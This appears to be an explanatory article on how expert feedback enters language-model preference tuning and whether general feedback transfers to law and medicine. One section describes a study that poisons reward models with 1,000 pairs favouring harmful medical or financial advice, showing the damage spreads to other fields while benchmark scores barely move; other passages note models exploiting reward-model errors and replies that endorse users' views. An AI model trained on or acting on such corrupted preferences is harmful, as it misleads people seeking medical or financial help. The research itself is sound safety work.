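# Expert feedback for aligning AI models in specialized fields: where it comes from, what it costs and whether it is needed

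## How does expert feedback enter a model's training?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they know from text and much of how they answer from people's judgments of their answers. A developer shows raters two or more replies to the same question, records which one they prefer, and trains the model to give replies like it. This is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the raters for the first preference-tuned chat models were generalists. But people now ask these models about medicine, law, chemistry and logistics, where a generalist often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

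Expert feedback consists of judgements on model answers, or material for judging them, from people who are trained in the relevant field and practise in it. Such experts are scarce and giving feedback takes up their time, so a practical question is whether tuning on general feedback also improves a model's answers in specialized fields, or whether each field needs feedback from its own experts.

### One question, from raw text to a tuned answer

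Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin and my knee hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows clotting, ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, and the combination can cause a serious bleed. A pharmacist would normally recommend another painkiller.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. That text includes drug leaflets and textbooks, so the fact about warfarin is probably in the model from the start. But the model does not yet reliably answer questions. RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, shows how a large pretrained model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and fragments of web-page chronology. Such a model might follow the knee question with a second forum post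 about a sore knee.

Developers collect questions paired with good written answers and train the model to imitate the answers. A pharmacist, for example, can contribute directly by writing some of them. However, this method trains the model to reproduce one particular answer word by word, and it gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

Preference tuning supplies those examples and requires less of the expert. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that judging is much easier than writing. A person who could not write a good answer can often pick it out from a pair. So the developer has the model draft two replies, A and B, and the pharmacist picks A. Answer A warns about bleeding, suggests paracetamol for a few days and tells the user to ring the clinic that monitors the warfarin. Answer B says yes, take it with food, and adds friendly advice on resting the knee.

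One choice teaches little, and no developer can put a pharmacist behind every reply. The usual solution is a reward model, a model trained to score answers as raters would. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to people's choices:

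P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater actually chose, which is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training therefore changes the scores much more if the rater chose B. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. A score on its own doesn't measure safety or truth, and it predicts a rater's choice only when compared with another answer's score.

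In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them by forecasting the raters' judgments, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for this method, also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted far from how it behaved after the imitation stage. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained hard to raise its scores will exploit its mistakes.

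### What the raters could not see

A careful rater who, unlike the pharmacist, has never heard of the interaction will think answer B is better because it is direct, warm and practical. If enough raters choose this way, the reward model will score B above A, and reinforcement learning will train the model to produce more answers like B. A reward model can learn only from what its raters were able to notice, and the formula uses only which answer they preferred, not whether they chose it from knowledge of pharmacology or because they liked its friendly tone.

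Ratings also bring other influences into training. According to Lambert, a single score combines helpfulness, honesty, format and length with the rater's psychology and culture and the layout of the rating screen, among other things. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and their model began hedging on simple questions that had a clear answer. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned this habit from the ratings.

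Expertise solves only part of this problem. The raters of 2022 could not see the setting in which a reply would be read, and a cardiologist who rates a single message without the patient's history also lacks context. The cardiologist can spot a wrong dose but may not be able to tell whether a dose suits that patient.

### Rubrics, judge models and automatic checks

Experts can also specify in advance what a good answer must contain by writing a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, for answers to a given question. Answers are then usually checked against the rubric by a judge model, which is a general language model that the developer prompts, but does not specially train, to grade or compare answers.

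Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal for medical and scientific questions. In one version of their method the judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Their weights were 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A rubric for the knee question might have one of each:

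| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Offers a safer painkiller | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Suggests resting the knee | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids approving ibuprofen without a clinician's advice | 0.9 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 0.3/2.9 = 0.10 |

During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, a small judge model scored them against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the algorithm shifted the model towards the better ones. Gunjal and colleagues wanted a grader to be able to check each criterion without knowing the field. An expert such as a pharmacist can then put their knowledge into the rubric once, and a cheap judge model can apply it to thousands of answers. In this experiment, no clinician wrote the training rubrics for the main medical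 dataset. A language model derived them from reference answers, which are answers accepted as correct.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that a rubric written in advance cannot realistically cover every unexpected pattern in a model's answers, and that rubrics tend to describe what is wanted more than what is not. If the model starts recommending an obscure herbal remedy that also affects clotting, the rubric above will not catch it.

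The simplest signal is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check or a measurement, with no human opinion at the time of scoring. If the knee question is rewritten as a multiple-choice exam item, a program can compare the model's letter with the answer key and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues note that this is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Someone who knows the subject still has to write the key. Comparing letters also doesn't check the model's reasoning, which is why *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, treats rubrics as a useful addition even where a correct answer exists.

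### Who counts as an expert

In medicine and law, the obvious marker of expertise is a licence, which shows that a person has passed the profession's examinations and answers to a regulator. Years of practice also matter, because much of what practitioners know about ordinary cases isn't in textbooks. Specialty matters too, since a dermatologist holds the same licence as a haematologist but may have had little to do with warfarin since medical school. Most chemists and freight planners don't need a licence, so their expertise has to be judged by experience and track record.

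Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for OpenAI's first instruction-following models, using Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured how well they recognized harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. For each question, they ranked between four and nine answers (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor.

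This suited the work, since more than half of the prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which an attentive reader can judge fairly. But the researchers also told contractors that they should generally skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This probably reduced the data on topics where a specialist would have had the most to say.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that by June 2026 the company was working with more than 260 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, who had reviewed over 700,000 sample responses. The physicians check whether a response is accurate, complete and suitably cautious, and whether it should tell the user more clearly to see a doctor. Physician advisers also write realistic health scenarios and the rubrics for them before there are any responses to review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health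 in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

### How to measure agreement

Experts do not always agree, and their disagreements carry over into a reward model trained on their choices. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For larger panels, the disagreement rate, the share of items on which the experts are not unanimous, is often more informative.

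Percentage agreement flatters raters when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two pharmacists might each judge 100 answers, call 90 of them safe, and agree on 84. Two people who labeled answers "safe" at random 90% of the time would, on average, both say "safe" on 81 answers and both say "unsafe" on 1, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82), or about 0.11, because the pharmacists hardly agree about which answers are dangerous. If each had called half of the answers safe, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

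The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on questions that mostly needed no special training. That is a kappa of roughly 0.45, assuming they would agree half the time by chance.

### The transfer view and the scarcity view

Transfer is improvement in one field that results from training on feedback from another. On the transfer view, capable general models need little or no expert feedback from each field. The argument is that if a model has already learned a fact about warfarin in pretraining, feedback only has to bring out a way of answering, and the qualities of a good answer (getting the facts right, admitting doubt, warning of danger) are much the same in pharmacy and law. Ouyang and colleagues gave this view early support. Their model followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, though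 both were rare in its tuning data. They thought this was important because supervising a model on every task would cost too much, but their evidence was a few hand-picked examples, without measurements.

Lambert's *RLHF Book* argues that the pretrained model determines most of the finished model's potential, and that RLHF generalizes across fields far better than imitation does. It rejects the extreme view that tuning teaches only style. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says the leading general models have already had so much training as judges that a developer rarely needs a specialized judge, unless the task involves private data.

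The scarcity view starts from that exception. It holds that each field needs its own expert feedback, which is scarce and largely held by established firms that already have the field's content, expert staff or usage records, such as legal publishers and vendors of health-record software. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) drew an early version of the distinction. It argued that general preferences can come from almost anyone, whereas the preferences of a particular group or setting have to come from that group or setting, and few such data exist. The study itself illustrates the shortage, since it used ChatGPT to play the practitioners. For law, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should test reward models on legal answers and not assume that success on general ones will carry over. Yet its best legal judges were general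 models, which gives the transfer view some support. On ownership, Lambert reports that the leading AI laboratories treat human preference data as an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy.

If the transfer view is right, a few thousand more judgements from pharmacists should barely improve a strong general model, and any gain should shrink with each new generation. Under the scarcity view, those judgements should bring gains that no amount of extra general feedback can match, and whoever holds them should have the better product. Which view is right may also depend on the criterion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, inferred that standards of helpfulness carry over between subjects, but that a model needs exposure to news to learn the conventions of news summaries.

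### Knowing, judging and behaving

Much of the argument between the two camps comes from conflating three claims about a general model: that it knows the field, that it can judge answers in it, and that it behaves as the field's standards require.

A model that picks "avoid ibuprofen" from four options on an exam knows about the drug interaction, but judging answers takes more than knowledge. LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in law, identified the better of two answers to questions of legal knowledge 83.5% of the time. With pairs of drafted legal documents, it chose the better one only 54.8% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Over the whole test, it did no better than a general model of similar size. Huang and colleagues, who ran the test, take this as a sign that solving legal tasks and evaluating legal answers may be separate abilities.

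Behaviour is harder to test because the model has to recognise the relevant question without being asked it. Suppose a user mentions warfarin early in a long conversation about travel plans and later asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. A model that can describe the interaction when asked, and that prefers the cautious answer when shown both, may still reply with a dose. Professional standards include many duties that must be carried out unprompted, such as asking before advising, referring the case to someone else, and declining when there is too little material to go on. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models to favour an answer that abstains when the retrieved legal documents do not support a conclusion. The reward models got better at picking such answers out of a pair. The paper leaves to future work a check by legal experts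 and a test of whether a legal research tool trained with these reward models would abstain more often when it should.

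## Does general preference tuning carry over to specialized fields?

One way to test transfer is to measure how often a reward model trained on general preferences picks the answer that people trained in a field consider better. Huang and colleagues built such a test for Chinese law. Their LegalRewardBench, published in October 2026, contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions.

### A test of legal judgment

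The questions cover 41 kinds of task, including reciting a statute, extracting a timeline from a case file, analysing evidence, predicting a prison sentence and drafting an indictment. Each question has a reference answer. About 30 models answered the questions, with between 3 billion and a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). Except in drafting tasks, the models had to give their analysis before their final answer, so that faulty reasoning would be visible.

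Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question. Simple formulas scored a few tasks. For example, an answer predicting a criminal sentence lost one point out of 100 for each month of error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all other answers against the rubrics. The researchers then paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%. Five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the pairs, and the test included only those where the student agreed with the automatic score.

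This filter removes mistakes, but it also removes every pair on which a law student and Gemini disagreed. Legal training may matter most in those cases, so the test probably makes general models look better than they are. The checkers were also students, not practising lawyers. In a double-blind check of a 5% sample, annotators agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was only 65% on legal analysis but 96% on drafting. The drafting figure is weaker evidence of independent judgment, because annotators could read the automatic scorer's reasoning on those long documents before they decided.

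### Large general models judge best

Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time when simply prompted to act as a judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so 83.7% of the time. The two best specially trained reward models scored about 78%, and the weakest 63%. But all of the trained reward models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so this partly compares large models with small ones.

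Giving the judge a reference answer helped a great deal. Claude's score rose to 91.8%. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-14B improved from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost matching Claude's score without a reference answer. An accepted answer from someone who knows the law can therefore close most of the gap between a small judge and a very large one. Reference answers helped less with drafting, where GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 did worse with one than without. A defence pleading can take many acceptable forms, and a judge given only one of them may mark down the others.

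Rubrics were less useful when the judges had to write their own. Claude's score fell to 86.0%, GPT-4o's rose by about a point, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and missed the legal issue.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A company has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan, and the question is what the authority should do next. Both answers recommend a written demand, an additional fine and an application to the court. The better answer gives the additional fine as 3% a day, capped at the amount of the original fine. The other limits the daily rate only to "a specified proportion", but it sets out its steps more neatly, so it could easily score higher on a rubric about clarity.

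The researchers also tested whether a better judge leads to better answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and ten judges each picked the best answer to each question. Ranked by the scores of the answers they picked, the judges came out in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the gains were modest. The small model averaged 51.0 without selection, 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 picked the answers, 52.4 with the best trained reward model, and 50.9 with the lowest-ranked judge. With so few questions, a difference of a point or so could be chance.

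### Do general preferences "hardly transfer" to law?

Huang and colleagues suggest that trained reward models did poorly because good legal preference data are scarce and "general-domain preferences hardly transfer to the legal domain", but their results support a milder conclusion. The fairest comparison is between judges built on the same base model, and their tables include several built on Qwen3-8B. Some of these output only a score, like the reward models described earlier, while others write a comparison of the two answers before naming the better one.

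| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | Added preference training | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | none | 75.7% |
| Outputs a score | general pairs | 78.1% |
| Outputs a score | 39,000 legal pairs | 73.0% |
| Writes a comparison | 39,000 legal pairs | 79.0% |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | none | 82.3% |

General preference training beat the prompted base model by about 2.5 points. Among judges that output a score, it also beat legal training by 5 points. However, the general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had far more data. Its developers used 26 million preference pairs (Puri and Prakash, 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*). Legal training did better only when the judge wrote a comparison, and then by less than a point.

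Other base models mostly show the same pattern. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 71.4%, compared with 56.2% for the prompted base model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 67.4% to 70.9%, although an older Skywork model built on the same base showed no gain. General preference tuning seems to carry over to legal judging, but it adds less when the base model is already good at it.

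The same may be true of legal training. On the older Qwen2.5-7B, the 39,000 legal pairs raised the score from 65.8% to 72.6% or 70.8%, depending on the method. On Qwen3-8B, the better method added only 3.3 points and the other lowered the score. The transfer view predicts weaker results on the newer model, though two base models are not enough to establish a trend.

However, the experiment did not test feedback from lawyers, because no practising lawyer compared the training answers. GPT-5.2 scored six answers to each legal question against a reference answer, then labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest as rejected. About 33,000 of the resulting pairs came from exam questions. The reference answers did bring in some legal expertise. Still, a supporter of the scarcity view could reasonably say that the legal reward models had learned to reproduce how another general model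 scored answers to law exams.

### Legal pairs with a flaw

A second legal study, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, at first seems to favour general data even more strongly. It uses 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria (its benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench). The researchers gave four models each question with ten passages of legal text. In half of the versions, they removed the passage containing the answer, so the right response was to abstain. Another language model labelled the responses.

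Before any tuning, Ministral-8B picked the better response in 59.3% of the test pairs. The researchers then tuned it on different sets of pairs:

| Tuning data for Ministral-8B | Correct choices on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| General pairs about using supplied text | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

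In the first three rows, general data beat legal data, and adding legal pairs to the general ones made the result slightly worse. The problem was length, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, and a model could learn to prefer responses of a certain length without learning when the evidence supported them. When the researchers rewrote the refusals and rejected answers to resemble the good answers in length and structure, the legal pairs did far better than the general ones.

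The test has only 156 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the legal questions were the same before and after the rewriting. A comparison between general and field-specific feedback can depend heavily on how well researchers prepare the field-specific data, and a poor result with such data doesn't show that models can't learn anything useful from field-specific feedback.

The researchers also tested their tuned models on American law. Ministral-8B improved by 16.2 points on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Before tuning, it had answered "yes" almost every time, so it got all of the "yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After tuning, it got 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions right. On bar exam questions, which involve more complicated facts, it gained 4.3 points, well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained less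 than 3 points on either test. The researchers think that checking a conclusion against a supplied text carries over more easily than legal reasoning specific to one jurisdiction.

### When the standard stays the same

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method designed to carry preferences from one field to another. It needs preference labels from the source field but only unlabelled text from the target field. The reward model has two outputs: one predicts which answers people preferred in the source field, and the other, called a critic, separates source texts from target texts. The underlying language model is trained to represent the texts so that the critic has more difficulty telling them apart. If this works, the preference score has to rely on features that the two fields share.

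Wu and Choudhury also derive a limit on the error in the target field:

target error ≤ source error + (K × W)/2

Here W measures how different the two sets of texts are, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar texts. Training is therefore meant to reduce both the source error and W. But the calculation assumes that one true standard of quality applies in both fields. If pharmacists and lawyers would judge the same answer differently, making their texts look alike to the model will not remove that disagreement.

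DIAL did best when the standard plausibly stayed the same:

| Change between source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, legal advice forum | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clean to noisy text, legal advice forum | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

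The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the correlation with human scores. With a new language or messier spelling, DIAL nearly matched a reward model trained on labeled target data. With long essays, it closed only about a seventh of the gap. An essay has an overall structure that a short argument lacks, and a model can't learn from unlabeled text how graders value that structure. None of these tests covered transfer from one profession to another, and the legal preferences came from Reddit users.

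What counts as a good answer can also change within a single subject. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote several versions of the same request for different readers, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery and an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Reward models had to pick the one answer out of four that suited each request. The strongest model tested was the same Skywork model that had scored 78.1% in law, but it picked correctly only about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doing well in a new subject evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular reader.

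### Tuning the model that answers

The results so far concern judges, but in a study published in January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues tuned the answering model itself. They trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summarizing news articles. In a second experiment, they trained models on preferences from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, compared each new answer with one from the original dataset.

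Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 16.0% of the news comparisons. Training it to imitate Reddit summaries raised this to 36.1%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, then raised it to 58.1% using Reddit preferences. This is a large improvement from feedback unrelated to news, but the same model won 89.9% of the comparisons on Reddit posts.

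The 32-point gap that Karouzos and colleagues emphasize can be misleading on its own. Another method, a form of reinforcement learning, had a gap of less than 4 points because it won only 62.6% on Reddit. On news it won 58.8%, almost exactly as well as the method with the 32-point gap. For a developer who wants good summaries of news, the score on news matters more than the gap.

Material from the news domain helped more. The researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write news summaries and treated each one as better than the original human summary. Imitating these summaries raised the smaller model's win rate to 83.4%, and a tenth of the data worked just as well. This supports the scarcity view in one respect, since the smaller model needed examples from the new domain, but those examples came from a general model, not from journalists. The tuned model's summaries also became very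 similar to one another, and because a language model judged them, some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for the way language models write.

The cooking experiment is harder to interpret because tuning on engineering answers barely changed how well the models did on cooking. Karouzos and colleagues think standards of helpfulness carry over because they found almost no gap between engineering and cooking. Llama won 61.4% of the cooking comparisons before any tuning and 61.5% after imitation training and DPO on engineering answers. A second base model, OLMo-3-7B, moved from 57.3% to 57.5%.

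Karouzos and colleagues also point out that a judge model can reward an answer for being logical and confident even when it doesn't sound like someone who practises the craft. The judge missed this problem when a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model tuned on engineering answers described dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire, while the untuned model's answer was about flavouring the gravy.

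*MedLLM* (2026) reports another limit of preference tuning, in a very small medical model with about 0.1 billion parameters. Tuning greatly widened the gap between the probabilities the model gave to correct and incorrect answers, but it had little effect on accuracy. The model became more confident in distinctions it could already make. If this also holds for larger models, preference tuning can't supply medical facts that a model never learned, whether the preferences are general or about medical answers.

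Developers may use general preferences because they have no specialized ones. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) describes a model for the car industry that first learned from automotive material. Its developers then tuned it on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs. They plan to build an automotive preference set and repeat the tuning. If they keep the model and method fixed and change only the source of the preferences, the result would be a much cleaner test of the two views than most of the comparisons above.

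### Medical skill and transfer

A reward model can do very well in the field it was trained on and still be of little use elsewhere. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) therefore uses new examples from the training field to test whether a reward model has learned the preferences there, and examples from another field to test whether what it learned is still useful.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *MedPRMBench*, which studies process reward models, models that score each step in a chain of reasoning. They used language models to insert errors, such as an invented test result or a missing allergy check, into sound medical reasoning, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The researchers trained three models on 6,870 of the medical questions and tested them on another 6,500. They also tested the models on two mathematics benchmarks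 without further training.

| Base model | Medicine | ProcessBench (mathematics) | PRMBench (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 50.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 25.2 | 56.1 |

All three scores balance finding faulty steps against accepting sound ones, though each benchmark calculates this differently. The medical scores are almost the same, but Llama, which did best in medicine, did worst in mathematics. Nobody could have predicted this from the medical scores alone. Each row comes from a single training run, and mathematics isn't a profession like medicine, so the table can't show how a medical reward model would do in law.

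Transfer was also much better from medicine to mathematics than the reverse. Medical training raised Qwen3-8B's ProcessBench score from 10.8 to 55.3, and the resulting model beat six of nine reward models trained on mathematics. The best mathematical reward model caught only 31.7% of the faulty medical steps, compared with 75.7% for the medically trained Qwen3-8B. Looking for contradictions and unsupported claims is useful in both fields, but noticing that nobody asked about an allergy requires some idea of what a doctor should ask.

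In this test, a small specialized model also beat the large general ones, the reverse of the result in law. GPT-5.4, prompted to check each step, scored 75.4, about 11 points below the trained Qwen3-8B. However, the same procedure produced both the training and test errors, which probably gave the trained model an advantage it would not have with mistakes made by real models.

It is also unclear how much of the lead came from physicians. When Zheng and colleagues trained the model without the physicians' review, it still scored 84.8 overall, less than 2 points lower than with the review. But the review helped the model detect 6.6 percentage points more of the faulty steps and reduced false alarms on sound reasoning from 5.6% of cases to 2.1%. A physician's correction entered the data only if at least two of three language models supported it, so the experiment may understate what physicians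 could add where they see something that the models don't.

Some medical errors remained hard to catch. The trained model found 97.5% of wrong quantities but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. Removing the training examples with missing safety checks lowered the model's ability to find such errors by about 20 points more than removing the same number of other, similar examples, though the overall scores were nearly the same. So general error-checking carried over between fields, but this safety skill depended heavily on examples from the field.

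Medical training alone doesn't make a model a good judge, either. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on choosing between answers to questions about medical images, and compared their choices with the verdicts of three general practitioners. Models specialized in medicine struggled to beat chance, much as LegalOne did with legal drafting. Training on examples of judging improved the results substantially. All these models are now old, so their absolute scores matter less than that improvement.

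*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports that rewards built for medical questions also improved a model's answers in law and chemistry.

Training in other fields may help a model more in a field that its pretraining data covered well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in other fields clearly improved results in mathematics, coding and science. It helped little with logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables, which the paper notes are less common in pretraining data. By the same reasoning, general feedback should help less in a field whose working knowledge is in private records than in one with many public textbooks, though the study did not test this.

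A developer could also train one model on feedback pooled from many fields. In the same study, pooled training did as well as training on a single field, or better. For reward models, however, *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that fields interfered with one another. On a chat test outside the training fields, a reward model trained on the mixture scored 58.1%, slightly below its untrained base at 59.4%. A model that combined what separately trained specialists had learned scored 61.0%. These differences are small, but they suggest that a developer might collect feedback field by field and still produce one general reward model.

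### Harmful preferences spread too

Bad feedback can also carry over, and a small amount may be enough. In October 2026, Puri and Prakash trained each of two Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. They did the same with financial questions. The harmful answers were plausible and about as long as the sound ones. In one pair, about a two-year-old who has had a first seizure during a fever, the sound answer says that a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

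The researchers then tested the models on new pairs from eight fields. The results for the Skywork model built on Llama include these:

| Field of the test pairs | Before training | After harmful medical training | After harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 99% | 97% |
| Finance | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Law | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight fields | 0% | 88% | 98% |

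The figures show how often the model scored the harmful answer higher. To check whether any narrow medical training would have this effect, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 pairs in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. That copy favoured the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, so the harmful content caused most of the change. The rest may have arisen because the polite answers, like the harmful ones, tended to be vaguer and more reassuring.

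The researchers traced the reversal to the last step of the calculation. A reward model represents an answer as a vector, a long list of numbers, and scores it by how closely that vector points in a fixed direction. Before the narrow training, sound answers pointed about 78 degrees away from this direction and harmful ones about 93 degrees away, so sound answers scored higher. Narrow training of either kind left the two groups little more than a degree apart. Sound answers still scored slightly higher after the politeness training, but harmful ones scored higher after the harmful training. The same direction determines the score in every field, so a small shift learned from medical questions could reverse the ranking in law as well.

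A hospital or law firm that chose a reward model by its overall score on a general benchmark could easily miss this damage. On RewardBench 2, a widely used general benchmark, the two harmful versions lost only about 5 points and still beat the other, unmodified Skywork model.

The experiment was an extreme case, with every label reversed and all the advice written by language models. Ordinary raters make scattered mistakes, and the results don't show how many of those would cause similar harm. Puri and Prakash also didn't train an answering model with one of the damaged reward models. When they trained language models directly on the same pairs, the effect was weaker. The Llama model's preference for harmful answers rose from about 25% to between 54% and 71%, depending on the method.

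The result supports part of the transfer view, because it suggests that these reward models distinguish sound from harmful advice in much the same way across many fields. It doesn't show that good feedback from doctors would make a model better at law, because the original reward models already ranked every sound answer above the harmful one, which left nothing for good feedback to improve.

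## What do experts catch that other raters miss?

People without training in a field often can't tell sound advice from harmful advice, especially when a reply is pleasant to read, although the reward models that Puri and Prakash tested could already distinguish the two.

### Comfort and agreement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers notice when a comforting reply also accepts the writer's explanation of events. For example, someone might write that a friend hasn't answered a message for three days because she never really cared. A reply can comfort the writer with or without agreeing that the friend never cared.

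One study used about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judge models scored the roughly 9,000 replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing the user's reading of events. The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than those written without special instructions. But the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite.

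The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, who scored them with a simplified version of the same guide. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of those replies. The guide listed three kinds of endorsement, such as agreeing with the user's moral judgment of another person, and the trained raters agreed on 30 instances. A majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of these, or 60%, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters also caught 86% of instances of soothing, so they had particular trouble with endorsement.

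They found the three styles about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend replies averaged 2.87, the therapist replies 2.78 and the plain replies 2.73. A reward model trained on those ratings would score the therapist's way of answering nearly the same as the friend's.

The judge models came closer to the trained raters, as the kappas show:

| Ratings compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
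|---|---|---|---|
| One trained rater and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Lay average and the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

These kappas give partial credit when two ratings are close. An average is steadier than one person's ratings, so the last column doesn't show that the models judged endorsement better than a trained rater would. The two trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, so the 30 instances on which they agreed were probably the clearer ones. The lay majority still missed 12 of them.

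The lay raters missed the endorsement, a behaviour that a counsellor would want to know about. But endorsement is sometimes right, for example when somebody really has treated the user unfairly, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected anyone's mood or friendships.

### Wrong answers that read well

In medicine, other raters can miss plain errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health service, and had a language model answer them too. Four practising physicians graded the model's answers and rated 44% of them as low in accuracy. About 100 members of the public took part in each of three experiments.

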